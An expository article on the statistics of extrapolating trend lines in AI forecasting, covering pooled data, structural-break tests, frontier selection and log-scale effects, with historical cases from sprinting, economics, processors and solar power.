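# Single trend lines fitted to mixed data in AI forecasting

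## What a single trend line assumes

A trend line is a straight line fitted to data over time. Trend lines are now one of the main ways of estimating how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is progressing. Forecasters fit them to the computing power used to train AI models, the price of running the models and their scores on tests. For example, the time-horizon graph of the evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of task that models can complete. Analysts usually plot the logarithm of the quantity, because the quantities change by factors of tens or thousands, and then extend the line past the last data point, which is called extrapolation.

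The method takes two numbers and anyone can check it, but the formula returns a slope for any set of points, whether or not they belong together.

### The log-linear fit

The model is

log *y* = *a* + *bt*

where *y* is the quantity, *t* is time, *a* is the level at time zero and *b* is the slope. Least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the *a* and *b* that minimise the sum of squared residuals, a residual being the vertical distance from a point to the line. With natural logarithms the same equation reads *y* = e^*a* × e^(*bt*), so a straight line in logs amounts to a constant percentage growth rate. The quantity has doubled after a time *T* at which e^(*bT*) = 2, and the doubling time is therefore

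*T* = ln 2 / *b* ≈ 0.693 / *b*.

A slope of 1.19 a year gives a doubling time of 0.58 years, or 7 months. With base-10 logarithms the numerator is 0.301, and mixing up the two bases makes the doubling time wrong by a factor of 2.3. When the quantity falls, *b* is negative, and dropping the minus sign from the result gives the halving time.

Modest differences in slope compound into large differences in forecasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on combining test results, cites a possible speed-up in METR's time horizons during 2024, from doubling every 7 months to doubling every 4. Over two years, a 7-month doubling time gives about 11-fold growth (2^(24/7)), and a 4-month doubling time gives 64-fold growth (2^6). Starting from one-hour tasks, the horizon would reach about 11 hours at the slower rate and 64 hours, or more than a week and a half of full-time work, at the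 faster rate.

The slope of a single trend line describes more than the points on the chart only if those points come from one population, such as one kind of product with one typical growth rate. They must also come from one regime, a period in which one relationship holds. The rule for choosing points and the measuring instrument, whether that is a test, a price index or a unit of computing power, must stay the same from the first year to the last.

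The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of data. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, scores the same runs in two ways. Its "compute multiplier" divides the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score by the time the model needed. For leading models, this multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. The "performance multiplier" compares only the quality of the final result with the expert's, and it has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant change of pace. Both trends are correct, but they describe different quantities, so a forecaster who quotes a single doubling time for research skill is choosing between them.

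The compute multiplier is another example of how hard it is to keep a measure constant. Comparing every model with human experts cannot rank models that fall below the expert's first attempt, since they all receive the same multiplier on that task. For a model that passes the expert's best score, the comparison measures only how quickly it reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared each model with the nearest of three references (the early model GPT-4, the human experts and the recent model Opus 5.0) and converted between them. A bad conversion could bend the trend line where the reference changes. To check for this, they refitted the trend with every model compared directly with the experts, among other variations, and the median estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

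### Pooled groups

Pooling means fitting one line to observations from several groups as if they were one group. Suppose product A costs $8, $4 and $2 in years 0, 1 and 2. Product B, which is much more capable, enters at $256 in year 1 and costs $128 in year 2. Each product's price halves every year, but the least-squares line through the five logged prices rises.

| Year | Product A | Product B | Pooled line |
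|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8 | – | $14.5 |
| 1 | $4 | $256 | $17.7 |
| 2 | $2 | $128 | $21.5 |
| 3 (extrapolated) | $1 | $64 | $26.2 |

In base-2 logarithms, where one unit is one doubling, A's prices are 3, 2 and 1, and B's are 8 and 7. The pooled slope is 0.286 doublings a year, which is growth of about 22% a year, or a doubling every three and a half years.

A pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope inside the groups and the slope between the groups' averages, each weighted by its share of the spread in dates. The slope is −1 inside the groups. Between them it is +11, because the average log price rises from 2 to 7.5 while the average date moves only from year 1 to year 1.5. The between-group slope gets just 11% of the weight, but it is steep enough to make the pooled slope positive.

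The fitted slope changed because the mix of products changed, even though the trend within each product stayed the same, which is called a composition effect. It is also an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group can vanish or reverse in the combined data. The statistician Edward Simpson described it in 1951. The usual fix is to give each product its own intercept but a shared slope. In the example, this adds one parameter and recovers the yearly halving exactly.

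The line in the table is easy to distrust because it fits so badly. Its R², the share of the variation in the logged prices that the line accounts for, is below 0.01. But a pooled line can fit well and still mislead. Suppose ten products enter the market, one each year, each at four times the entry price of the one before, and each product's price halves in the year after it enters. If each product's price is recorded on entry and again a year later, the line through the 20 points rises 3.8-fold a year with an R² of 0.93, even though every product gets cheaper. That line is roughly right for someone who always buys the newest product, but a customer who uses it to predict what today's product will cost next year will expect the price to rise when it will actually halve.

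### Structural breaks

A structural break is a date at which the level or slope of the process behind the data changes. The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test in 1960, for a date that the analyst can name in advance. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then separate lines before and after the date, and compares the sums of squared residuals. In the notation of Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of econometrics lectures, with SSE for the single line's sum and SSE(*T*₁) for the two lines' sum with a break at date *T*₁, the statistic for a straight line is

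*F* = [(SSE − SSE(*T*₁)) / 2] / [SSE(*T*₁) / (*n* − 4)].

The 2 is the number of coefficients that may change (intercept and slope), *n* is the number of points, and the 4 is the number of coefficients in the two lines together. Splitting a sample can never increase the sum of squared residuals because, as *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) notes, the two-line model can always reproduce the single line by giving both halves the same coefficients. The test therefore checks whether the sum shrinks by more than chance would explain. With 20 points and a break date fixed in advance, an *F* above about 3.6 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that it would occur less than one time in twenty if there were no break.

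The test assumes that the break date was chosen in advance, but most people look at the chart first, see a bend and test for a break there. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured how this affects the test, using the logarithm of quarterly US output from 1948 to 1987. The largest *F* in the series was 6.14, at the start of 1950. If that date had been chosen in advance, the result would be significant at the 0.5% level, which is strong evidence of a break. Christiano then simulated 1,000 artificial histories with no break in trend and picked the date with the largest *F* in each. That *F* was 6.14 or more in over 40% of them. In the same simulations, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% and textbook thresholds found a "break" 98% of the time. The textbook thresholds were too low for these data even at a fixed date, but after correcting them the false alarm rate was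 still about 70%.

A plausible reason for choosing a date gives only limited protection against false alarms. When Christiano searched only 1973–78, the years of the oil shocks, the corrected 5% test still gave false alarms about 20% of the time. Testing only one date does not help either if a colleague suggested it after seeing the whole series.

One remedy is to use a test that accounts for the search for a break date. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 1993) derives the distribution of the largest statistic over a range of candidate dates. Ordinary theory fails here because, under the hypothesis of no break, there is no break date to estimate. For two coefficients, when the search skips the first and last 15% of the sample, the 5% threshold is 11.72 (Andrews 2003, a corrigendum under the same title), compared with about 6 for one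 fixed date. Andrews's statistic is twice *F* for a straight line, so the equivalent *F* threshold rises from about 3 to nearly 6.

A series may also have more than one break. The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to multiple breaks in 1998, and Boldea and Hall (2025) describe the procedure in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*. The analyst first tests no breaks against some, then one against two, then two against three, and stops when a test fails to reject the smaller number. Repeated testing also increases false alarms, so Boldea and Hall advise using a 1% level for each test in a sequence of up to five. They also advise bootstrapping rather than relying on printed thresholds, even where these exist. To do this, the analyst generates many artificial series from the no-break model, using the residuals of the actual data, and checks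 how often the search finds a break as strong as the observed one.

In small samples, a bootstrap can overturn a result. Hansen searched for a break in US output growth from 1960 to 2011 and got a p-value of 0.008 from the standard theory. The p-value is the chance of a statistic at least as large as the one observed when there is no break. A bootstrap of the same data gave a p-value of 0.106.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn looked for a break in the trend across 17 models that were at the frontier when they came out. They tested every release date that left at least three models on each side, then compared the highest *F* statistic with those from 3,000 resampled series that had no break. For the compute multiplier, *F* peaked at 26.5 at the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, with a p-value below 0.001. The doubling time was 14.0 months before that date and 3.0 months after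 it. For the performance multiplier, *F* peaked at the same date at 7.2, but the bootstrap p-value was 0.12, so they kept one line. An ordinary Chow test, which assumes the date was chosen beforehand, would have given a p-value of about 0.008. The 7.2 would have been significant even by Andrews's large-sample threshold.

R² would not have helped tell the two series apart, because it was 0.82 for the single line that was rejected and 0.83 for the one that was kept.

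Another way to compare one line with two is to charge for the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with the score

BIC = *n* ln(SSE / *n*) + *q* ln *n*,

where *q* is the number of fitted parameters and the lower score wins. A break adds an intercept, a slope and a date. With 20 points, the squared residuals then have to fall by at least 36% before BIC prefers two lines. Boldea and Hall report that later work justifies a penalty three times as large for a break date as for a coefficient, since a free choice of date gives so much room to fit noise. That raises the required fall to 53%. For the 17 models in *TasteVal* the two requirements are 39% and 57%. Splitting the compute multiplier's line cut the squared residuals by about 80%, enough on either version. Splitting the performance multiplier's line cut them by 53%, so ordinary BIC would choose two lines and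 the stricter version one. The stricter version agrees with the bootstrap.

A better fit is weak evidence for a model unless the comparison penalizes extra parameters. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a model built from S-shaped curves to METR's time horizons and gets a smaller error than METR's exponential. The S-curve model forecasts a plateau in the near future, while the exponential keeps rising. The paper notes that its model has more parameters, "so this comparison is not rigorous".

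All these safeguards make breaks harder to find, and breaks are already hard to find with about 20 points. Suppose 20 models are released one per quarter, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logs, so a typical point is a factor of 1.65 above or below the line. Halfway through, the doubling time drops from 7 months to 4, which raises the slope from 1.19 to 2.08 a year. Separate lines through the ten earlier and ten later models estimate that change with a standard error of 0.31, so the change is nearly three standard errors. If only five models follow the break, the standard error doubles to 0.64 and the same change is only 1.4 standard errors, so a test will usually miss it even if the analyst knows the date. Failing to reject the single line in a sample of this size is therefore weak evidence that the trend is stable.

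This problem is worst for forecasters, because the breaks that matter most to them are recent. Hansen points out that tests that search for a break have low power near the end of the sample. Even a clear break may be hard to date. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs, the break fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in only 48% of draws, though in most of the others it fell on a nearby release. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the interval for the recent doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months. Over two years, the wider interval implies growth of between 28-fold and roughly 18,000-fold.

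A test can reject a single line even when the trend has no break. If growth speeds up smoothly, two straight segments will fit the curve better than one, and *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* proves that for a broad class of smooth curves, a break test will almost certainly reject the single line once the sample is large enough. The residuals of the single line in *TasteVal* were positive at both ends and negative in the middle, a pattern that either a kink or a smooth acceleration would produce. The distinction matters for extrapolation because the growth rate is constant after a kink but keeps rising on an accelerating curve.

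There is little agreement on what to do once a break is established. Hansen finds no good theory of forecasting after breaks and recommends the simple approach of fitting only the data after the estimated break date. In principle, the fit should include some of the earlier data, because a few outdated points bias the slope slightly but make its estimate much less variable. This is one reasonable argument for fitting a line to a longer period than the tests alone would support.

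### Frontier selection

Many AI charts deliberately leave out most of the available points and keep only those that set a record when they appeared, a practice called frontier selection. This is reasonable for forecasting what the best system will be able to do in 2028, since the mediocre systems of 2024 are of little use for that. But the resulting line describes the upper edge of the data, and its slope can differ from the growth rate of typical systems, which may fall behind the edge or catch up with it.

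Selecting only record-setting models also favours lucky measurements, because a model whose measurement error happens to be favourable is more likely to set a record. Suppose 20 successive models are equally good and their measured scores differ only by noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logs. On average, three or four of them will set a record, counting the first, and by the twentieth model the record will be about 2.5 times the true level. A line through the records would show growth even though the models had not improved. The distortion is small when real progress is fast compared with the noise, because almost every new leading model then sets a record. It is most serious for slow-moving quantities and short periods.

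Analysts often use looser rules than requiring each model to set a record, so readers can't tell from the word "frontier" which rule an analyst used. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted only models that were at the frontier when released, which excluded three Chinese models, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. They kept GPT-5.4 in the fit even though its compute multiplier of 0.21 was below the 0.28 of the older GPT-5.2, so they did not require each model to set a record on their own measure. This approach avoids some of the luck in record-setting, but analysts who use it must judge which models count as leading.

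The rule for choosing which models to fit can also have little to do with performance. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects AI capabilities to the end of 2030 from METR's data, but fits its line only to models with "gpt" in their names, which are 10 of the 32 models and are spread over nearly seven years. This excludes every rival developer's flagship and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, but includes gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for others to download and run. Names are a poor guide to which products form a series, though a single company's products might make a cleaner series than a mixture.

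A rule for including models does the most damage when it changes partway through a data set. If the data set includes every model up to some year and only the leading ones afterwards, that change alone raises the later points and steepens the fitted slope. No test on the finished series can distinguish this from real acceleration, because the series has no record of the excluded models, so one has to know how the data were collected.

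### Effects of the logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. A single chart can therefore show a quantity that has grown a millionfold, and the scale suits quantities whose errors are proportional to their size. The scale also makes large errors look small. A residual of 0.5 in natural logs is barely visible on a chart that covers six powers of ten, but if the line is at 100 hours, points 0.5 above and below it are at 165 and 61 hours.

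A high R² is therefore weak evidence of constant growth, because anything that rises steadily over the period will correlate strongly with the date, whatever the shape of the rise. If a quantity's growth rate starts at zero and climbs steadily, its logarithm follows *t*². Even with no noise, a straight line fitted to the logs has an R² of 0.94. By the end of the data the true growth rate is twice the fitted one, and the gap widens with extrapolation. The pattern of the residuals shows the curvature, as it did in *TasteVal*, but R² alone would not.

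The last complication arises on the way back from logs to ordinary units. The fitted line estimates the average of log *y*. Taking the exponential of an average log does not give the average of *y*. It gives the median, the value that *y* is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, provided that the errors are symmetric on the log scale. The mean is higher, because an error of +1 in logs multiplies the quantity by 2.7 and adds more than an error of −1 takes away. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*,

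mean = median × e^(*s*²/2).

The mean is 1.13 times the median when *s* = 0.5, 1.65 times when *s* = 1, and 7.4 times when *s* = 2. For errors that are not normal, the statistician Naihua Duan proposed a substitute, the smearing estimate, which takes the exponential of each residual, averages the results and multiplies the median by that average.

For many purposes the median is the better answer because it describes the typical case. R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) explains that forecasts have to be means if they will be added together, because medians do not generally sum to the median of the total. Back-transformed forecasts of spending are medians, so adding them up across many companies gives a total that is too low.

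If the scatter around the line stays constant, the correction multiplies every forecast by the same factor and doesn't change the doubling time. But the effect of uncertainty about the slope grows as the forecast extends further ahead. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to doubling times of 7 months and 4 months, which imply 11-fold and 64-fold growth over two years. Averaging the two forecasts in logs gives 26-fold growth, while their ordinary mean is about 37-fold. Over four years, the two averages are roughly 690-fold and 2,100-fold.

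## Forecasts outside AI that failed when the trend changed, or did not

Forecasters in athletics, economics, computing and energy extended trend lines long enough ago that their forecasts can now be checked. Some of the trends had ended before the forecast or ended soon after it. Others continued for years after experts expected them to slow.

### Olympic sprint times

Women first ran the Olympic 100 metres in 1928, and over the rest of the century their winning times fell faster than the men's. In *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004) fitted one straight line to the men's winning times and another to the women's. The lines crossed just before the 2156 Games, for which they gave winning times of 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 for men. The fits used times in seconds, not their logarithms, and had R² values of 0.79 and 0.88. The team also tried curves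 with more parameters, but these did not fit significantly better.

The crossing date depends on a small difference between two slopes. The forecasts for 2008 and 2156 imply that the men's time falls by 0.011 seconds a year and the women's by 0.017. The predicted gap of 0.84 seconds in 2008 shrinks by about 0.006 seconds a year, so it takes about 145 years to close. A slight change in either slope moves the date by decades, which is why the 95% interval ran from 2064 to 2788, even assuming that both trends stay straight.

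The table extends the two lines at those rates and compares them with the winning times, in seconds.

| Games | Men, forecast | Men, actual | Women, forecast | Women, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.73 | 9.69 | 10.57 | 10.78 |
| 2012 | 9.69 | 9.63 | 10.50 | 10.75 |
| 2016 | 9.64 | 9.81 | 10.44 | 10.71 |
| 2020 (held in 2021) | 9.59 | 9.80 | 10.35 | 10.61 |
| 2024 | 9.55 | 9.79 | 10.30 | 10.72 |

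Both winners in 2008 finished within the forecast's margins of error, 0.144 seconds for men and 0.232 for women. Calling Bullshit's *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a case study from a teaching site about misleading statistics, found that the results of the first three Games after 2004 all fell within the original confidence intervals. But refitting the lines with those results pushed the crossing back by more than eighty years.

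By 2024 the men's line was 0.24 seconds too fast and the women's 0.42. Repeating the winning times of 2004 (9.85 and 10.93 seconds) as the forecast for all five Games would have reduced the average error from 0.14 to 0.11 seconds for men and from 0.28 to 0.22 for women.

Nature published several replies. In the best known, reprinted in Calling Bullshit, Kenneth Rice pointed out that on the same analysis sprinters would record times below zero in about 2636. The women's line must therefore fail eventually, but not necessarily before 2156. Another reader objected, more usefully, that one result per Games is a tiny sample. Averaging the ten best times of every year would give 40 times as much data, and those averages visibly curve. The same reader suspected that the "linear" trend was really several curved pieces: a period when athletes kept adding training sessions, a ceiling on training around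 1980, then a period when drug testing removed some of the fastest competitors. If so, the line pooled several regimes, and the sample was too small to reveal them.

World records support this objection. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, finds that the gap between men's and women's records essentially stopped narrowing in the 1980s. Across the Olympic running events, the gap averaged 10.2% in January 1990 and 11.2% in January 2024. The trend had ended well over a decade before the forecast. In an earlier forecast, from 1992, the physiologists Brian Whipp and Susan Ward predicted that women would overtake men in the marathon in 1998.

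Whipp and Ward assumed that average speed rises linearly, whereas Tatem and colleagues assumed that finishing time falls linearly. As Rohrer notes, these assumptions contradict each other, because speed is distance divided by time. The choice between them makes little difference within the range of the data but a large difference far outside it. Converting the two sprint lines to speeds in 1928 and 2004, and drawing straight lines through those speeds, moves the crossing from 2156 to about 2317.

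*Calling Bullshit* suggests that the original paper was a deliberate joke about extrapolation. But its statistics were conventional, and neither the R² nor the comparison with other curves revealed a problem with the extrapolation.

### Breaks in output and productivity

Economists work with much longer series, in which a missed break can distort more than the slope. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser examined 14 long-run US series, including output, employment and prices, and concluded that nearly all of them had a "unit root". In a series with a unit root, a shock shifts the path permanently, so the series has no fixed line to return to. In a "trend-stationary" series, shocks fade and the series returns to its trend line. After a recession, a forecaster should therefore expect output to grow fast until it catches up if it is trend-stationary, but to resume growing from the lower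 level if it has a unit root.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that a single break in a trend can make a series look as if it has a unit root, meaning that shocks to it never fade. Suppose output fluctuates around a trend line that drops once and then continues at the old slope. A single line fitted to all the data misses the drop, so the residuals stay on the same side of the line for years at a time, as they would with a unit root. Standard tests then fail to reject the unit root, and Perron proved that collecting more data does not solve the problem.

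Perron therefore allowed for one break in each series. In the Nelson–Plosser data, the break was the 1929 crash, which lowered the level. In postwar quarterly US output, it was the 1973 oil shock, which was followed by a lower trend slope. With these breaks included, he rejected the unit root for 11 of the 14 Nelson–Plosser series and for postwar output.

A one-time change in level and a change in growth rate cause different forecast errors. If output falls by 20% and then resumes its old growth rate, the old trend line stays 25% too high. If the growth rate changes, the error keeps growing. US output per hour grew by roughly 2.8% a year before 1973 and by about half that over the next two decades, so a forecast that extended the pre-1973 line to 1995 would have been about a third too high.

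A weakness of Perron's result is that he took the break dates from history. He acknowledged that his conclusion requires treating the two events as external to the ordinary process that generates the data. Christiano's simulations of false breaks in US output are a reason for caution, since everyone knew about 1929 and 1973 before running a test. In 1992, Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews estimated the break date from the data instead, and the evidence against a unit root became weaker for many of the series.

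Growth can also speed up after a break. In *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Ben-David and Papell (1994) found that most of the 16 countries they studied grew at about twice their earlier rate after a sudden drop in output. A forecaster who responded to the drop by lowering the slope would have made the forecast worse.

Economists also took longer to recognise the productivity slowdown of the 1970s than a chart of the period now suggests. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, point out that a shift in long-run growth is hard to distinguish from a passing fluctuation while it is happening. They found that a simple rule of gradual updating describes how economists revised their long-run forecasts in the 1970s and in the 1990s, when growth sped up.

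### Location shifts

According to *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, "naive devices" that merely extrapolate have often beaten economic forecasters' models, which are usually far more elaborate than a trend line. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a theory to explain why. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (2010), they assume that every economic model is wrong in some way and that the economy sometimes shifts without warning, and they attribute most of the forecast error to these shifts.

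A simple model shows why. Let

*y* = *θ* + *β*(*z* − *κ*) + error,

where *y* is the quantity to forecast, *θ* is its long-run average, *z* is something that influences it, and *κ* is the average of *z*. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know about *z* and leaves it out. The forecasts get noisier, but they are still right on average, because *z* − *κ* averages zero. The same is true if *β* changes. But if *θ* moves to a new value *θ*\*, every forecast is wrong by *θ*\* − *θ* on average until the forecaster notices and re-estimates it. This change in the average is a location shift. A poor model can therefore forecast about as well as it fits the past, while a model that was exactly right until yesterday can fail badly.

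To apply this to a trend line, let *y* be the annual growth rate, so that *θ* is the slope. If growth falls from 2% to 0.5%, a forecaster who keeps the old slope overestimates growth by 1.5 percentage points every year, and their forecast of the level is nearly 8% too high after five years.

The UK's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), had a similar problem after the financial crisis of 2007–09. In Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Jennifer Castle and Hendry plot the five-year productivity forecasts that the OBR made twice a year. The forecasts kept predicting a return to the growth rate from before 2008, long after that growth had stopped, so on the chart they rise above the flat line of actual productivity.

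Castle and Hendry then recalculated the forecasts with a method that replaces the old average with a temporary one based on very recent data. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) fell from 3.63 to 1.21 points, on an index set to 100 for productivity at the start of 2009. This method could not have predicted the slowdown either, but it stopped repeating the same mistake. It did not need an explanation for the slowdown, which economists still lack.

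Forecasts that adapt quickly to recent data are less accurate when the trend is stable. Suppose annual growth varies randomly around a stable average. If a forecaster knows the average and predicts it, the error comes only from next year's random variation. Using last year's growth as the forecast adds last year's variation to the error, which doubles its variance. The larger error is worth accepting when shifts in the average are large or frequent.

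Castle and Hendry also reject the common claim that simple models are hard to beat. The average of all past data and the latest observation are both very simple forecasts, but the average does badly after a shift, while the latest observation adapts. A straight line fitted to thirty years of data behaves like the long average, so evidence that "naive" forecasts do well does not automatically support long trend lines.

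### How much old data to keep

Fitting only the data after a break, the simple approach that Hansen recommends, is often not the best choice. In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) work out when a forecaster who wants to minimize average squared error should include older data, which lowers variance but adds bias.

The trade-off is easiest to see with growth rates. Suppose average growth changed by *δ* percentage points *n* years ago, and annual growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of *σ*. The forecaster estimates the current average from the *n* years since the break and the last *m* years before it. The expected squared error of that estimate is

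(*mδ* / (*m* + *n*))² + *σ*² / (*m* + *n*).

The first term is the squared bias, which rises with *m*. The second is the variance, which falls. The sum is smallest at

*m* = *n* / (2*nδ*²/*σ*² − 1),

and if the denominator is zero or negative, the forecaster should use all the old data.

If the break is 1 point and the standard deviation is 2 points, the best choice four years after the break is to keep four years of data from before it. This cuts the expected squared error by a quarter compared with using only the new data. Twelve years after the break, the best choice is to keep only about two old years, which cuts the error by 8%. If the break is 3 points, keeping even one old year increases the error after either four or twelve years.

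Pesaran and Timmermann prove a more general version for regressions with several variables. Data from before the break are more useful when the break is small, when few observations have accumulated since, and when the data became noisier at the break. Their analysis assumes no further break during the forecast period.

The forecaster rarely knows the size or date of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest trying many starting dates and checking which would have given the best forecasts of recent observations. If the break is probably small, they expect averaging the forecasts from several starting dates to work better. They also recommend that even the shortest window have at least two or three observations per parameter, which means four to six points for a straight line.

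The difference between this advice and Hendry's emphasis on very recent data comes mostly from the size of the break. UK productivity growth fell from about 2% a year to about 0.5%. If annual growth typically varies by a percentage point around its average, the formula above gives no weight to the old data even two years after the break. In those first two years, however, nobody could be sure that the average had changed.

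### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. Intel launched its 486 processor in 1989 at 25 megahertz (MHz), or 25 million cycles a second. In late 2002 it sold a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.06 gigahertz (GHz), about 120 times as fast, which means clock speed had doubled roughly every two years. Extending that trend for another 20 years gives a forecast of about 3,600 GHz for late 2022. The fastest desktop processors then ran at about 6 GHz, and only in short bursts, so the forecast would have been about 600 times too high.

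The same two chips also give a line for the number of transistors, the switches that make up a processor. The 486 had 1.2 million and the Pentium 4 had 55 million, a doubling every two and a half years. Over the next 20 years that line rises to about 15 billion. Apple's M2, a laptop chip from 2022, has 20 billion. The comparison is imperfect because the M2 includes a graphics processor and other components that used to be separate, but the forecast is roughly right.

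For the same products over the same period, the trend line for transistor counts held while the one for clock speed failed, because clock speed depended on a condition that transistor counts did not.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by the same factor and lower its voltage to match. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

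*C* × *V*² × *f*,

where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. A smaller transistor has a lower capacitance and can switch faster. If the voltage falls too, the power per transistor falls exactly as fast as its area, so the chip runs faster without getting hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. The table shows one generation of chips, in which each dimension shrinks by a factor of 1.4.

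| Multiplied by | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor that works at a lower voltage must also switch on at a lower voltage, which makes it leak more current when it is off. The leakage rises roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt cut from the switch-on voltage. Supply voltages stopped falling at around 1 volt, and chip designers moved from the first column of the table towards the second, where each generation doubles the heat from the same area. In October 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4. Intel and its competitors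 held clock speeds nearly constant and used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip.

The semiconductor industry's own experts missed this too. Their 2001 roadmap projected clock speeds above 11 GHz in 2010 and close to 29 GHz in 2016. Nothing in the clock-speed data suggested otherwise, but power consumption did. Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, warned in 2001 that if the trend continued, chips would produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by about 2005. The fact that the two trends could not both continue was a better warning than any test of either trend alone.

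Most users wanted programs to run faster and didn't care about clock speeds or transistor counts. Program speed kept improving, but more slowly. John Hennessy and David Patterson's standard textbook on computer architecture puts the growth in single-core performance at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 and 23% a year from 2003 to 2011. Someone using clock speed as a stand-in for performance would have forecast far too much growth if they made the forecast in 2002, and far too little if they made it in 2005.

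### Bends that did not come

Forecasters also make the opposite error, expecting a trend to flatten before it does. Scott Alexander collected several examples in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and gradually flattens. Alexander accepts that every exponential trend must eventually flatten, but writes that "this doesn't necessarily happen at the exact moment you're doing your analysis".

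One of his examples is solar power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, repeatedly projected in its annual *World Energy Outlook* that yearly solar installations would stay near their current level or fall. Actual installations rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 400 in 2023. The main scenario of the 2015 edition had total capacity reaching roughly 1,000 gigawatts around 2040, but the world passed that mark in 2022.

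Astral Codex Ten describes solar deployment as growing at the same rate every year, but installations barely grew in 2012 or 2018. A forecaster looking at either year could reasonably have thought a plateau was starting. Still, the long-run trend was much closer to constant growth than to the IEA's flat forecasts.

The IEA says its solar projections were scenarios, not forecasts, and showed what would happen under policies that governments had already adopted or announced. This explains part of the gap between projected and actual growth. But governments kept adopting new policies as solar panels became cheaper, and panels became cheaper partly because manufacturers were making more of them. By holding policy fixed, the scenarios left out part of the process driving the trend. Anyone who used them as forecasts, as many people did, was assuming that growth would slow.

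Alexander's other official example is the United Nations' projections of birth rates. In countries where the birth rate was falling steadily, the UN repeatedly projected that the decline would slow or stop almost immediately. In 2019, for example, it expected South Korea's fertility rate to stay near 1.1 children per woman in the early 2020s. The rate fell to 0.72 in 2023, before rising slightly.

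The UN had more evidence for the bend in its forecasts than Astral Codex Ten suggests. Fertility had recovered from very low levels in several European countries. In the Czech Republic it rose from 1.13 in 1999 to 1.83 in 2021. Since 2010 the UN has used a statistical model that estimates such recoveries from the countries where they have already begun, most of them in Europe, and applies the result to others. This form of pooling is sensible when a country has had no recovery of its own. But it gave a poor forecast for South Korea, and the Czech rate has dropped sharply since 2021.

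The IEA's projections look much like the OBR's hedgehog chart when plotted, but the OBR kept expecting an old trend to return, while the IEA kept expecting a current one to stop. Each organisation's errors had the same sign year after year. A forecaster can notice a run of errors like that and correct for it without knowing why the trend has changed or persisted.

Alexander's list can't be used to estimate how often predicted bends fail to arrive, because he chose cases in which they failed to. A list of cases in which the trend did bend would include the clock-speed forecasts and one of his own illustrations, the airspeed record. Each new type of engine raised the record until it reached about 3,500 km/h, where it has stayed because nobody has had enough reason to pay for a faster aircraft.

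### When to expect a bend

Knowing that a physical limit exists helps little in predicting when a trend will bend. A 100-metre time cannot fall below zero seconds, but the women's trend line does not reach that limit until 2636, and it was already failing by 2024. An estimate of the fastest time a human body could manage would be more relevant. Even so, the gap between men's and women's records stopped narrowing in the 1980s, when both were still far from any such limit, and changes in training, opportunity and drug testing probably mattered more.

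Knowing the mechanism behind a trend is more useful, because it gives forecasters something else to measure. Clock speeds could rise without overheating the chip only while voltages fell, and engineers could see that voltages were approaching a floor. For solar power, the equivalent was the cost of panels, which kept falling. Someone who predicted a plateau in 2015 needed a reason to think that costs would stop falling or that something else, such as grid capacity, would limit installations. For UK productivity, economists had no agreed mechanism to check, so the best they could do was adapt their forecasts quickly.

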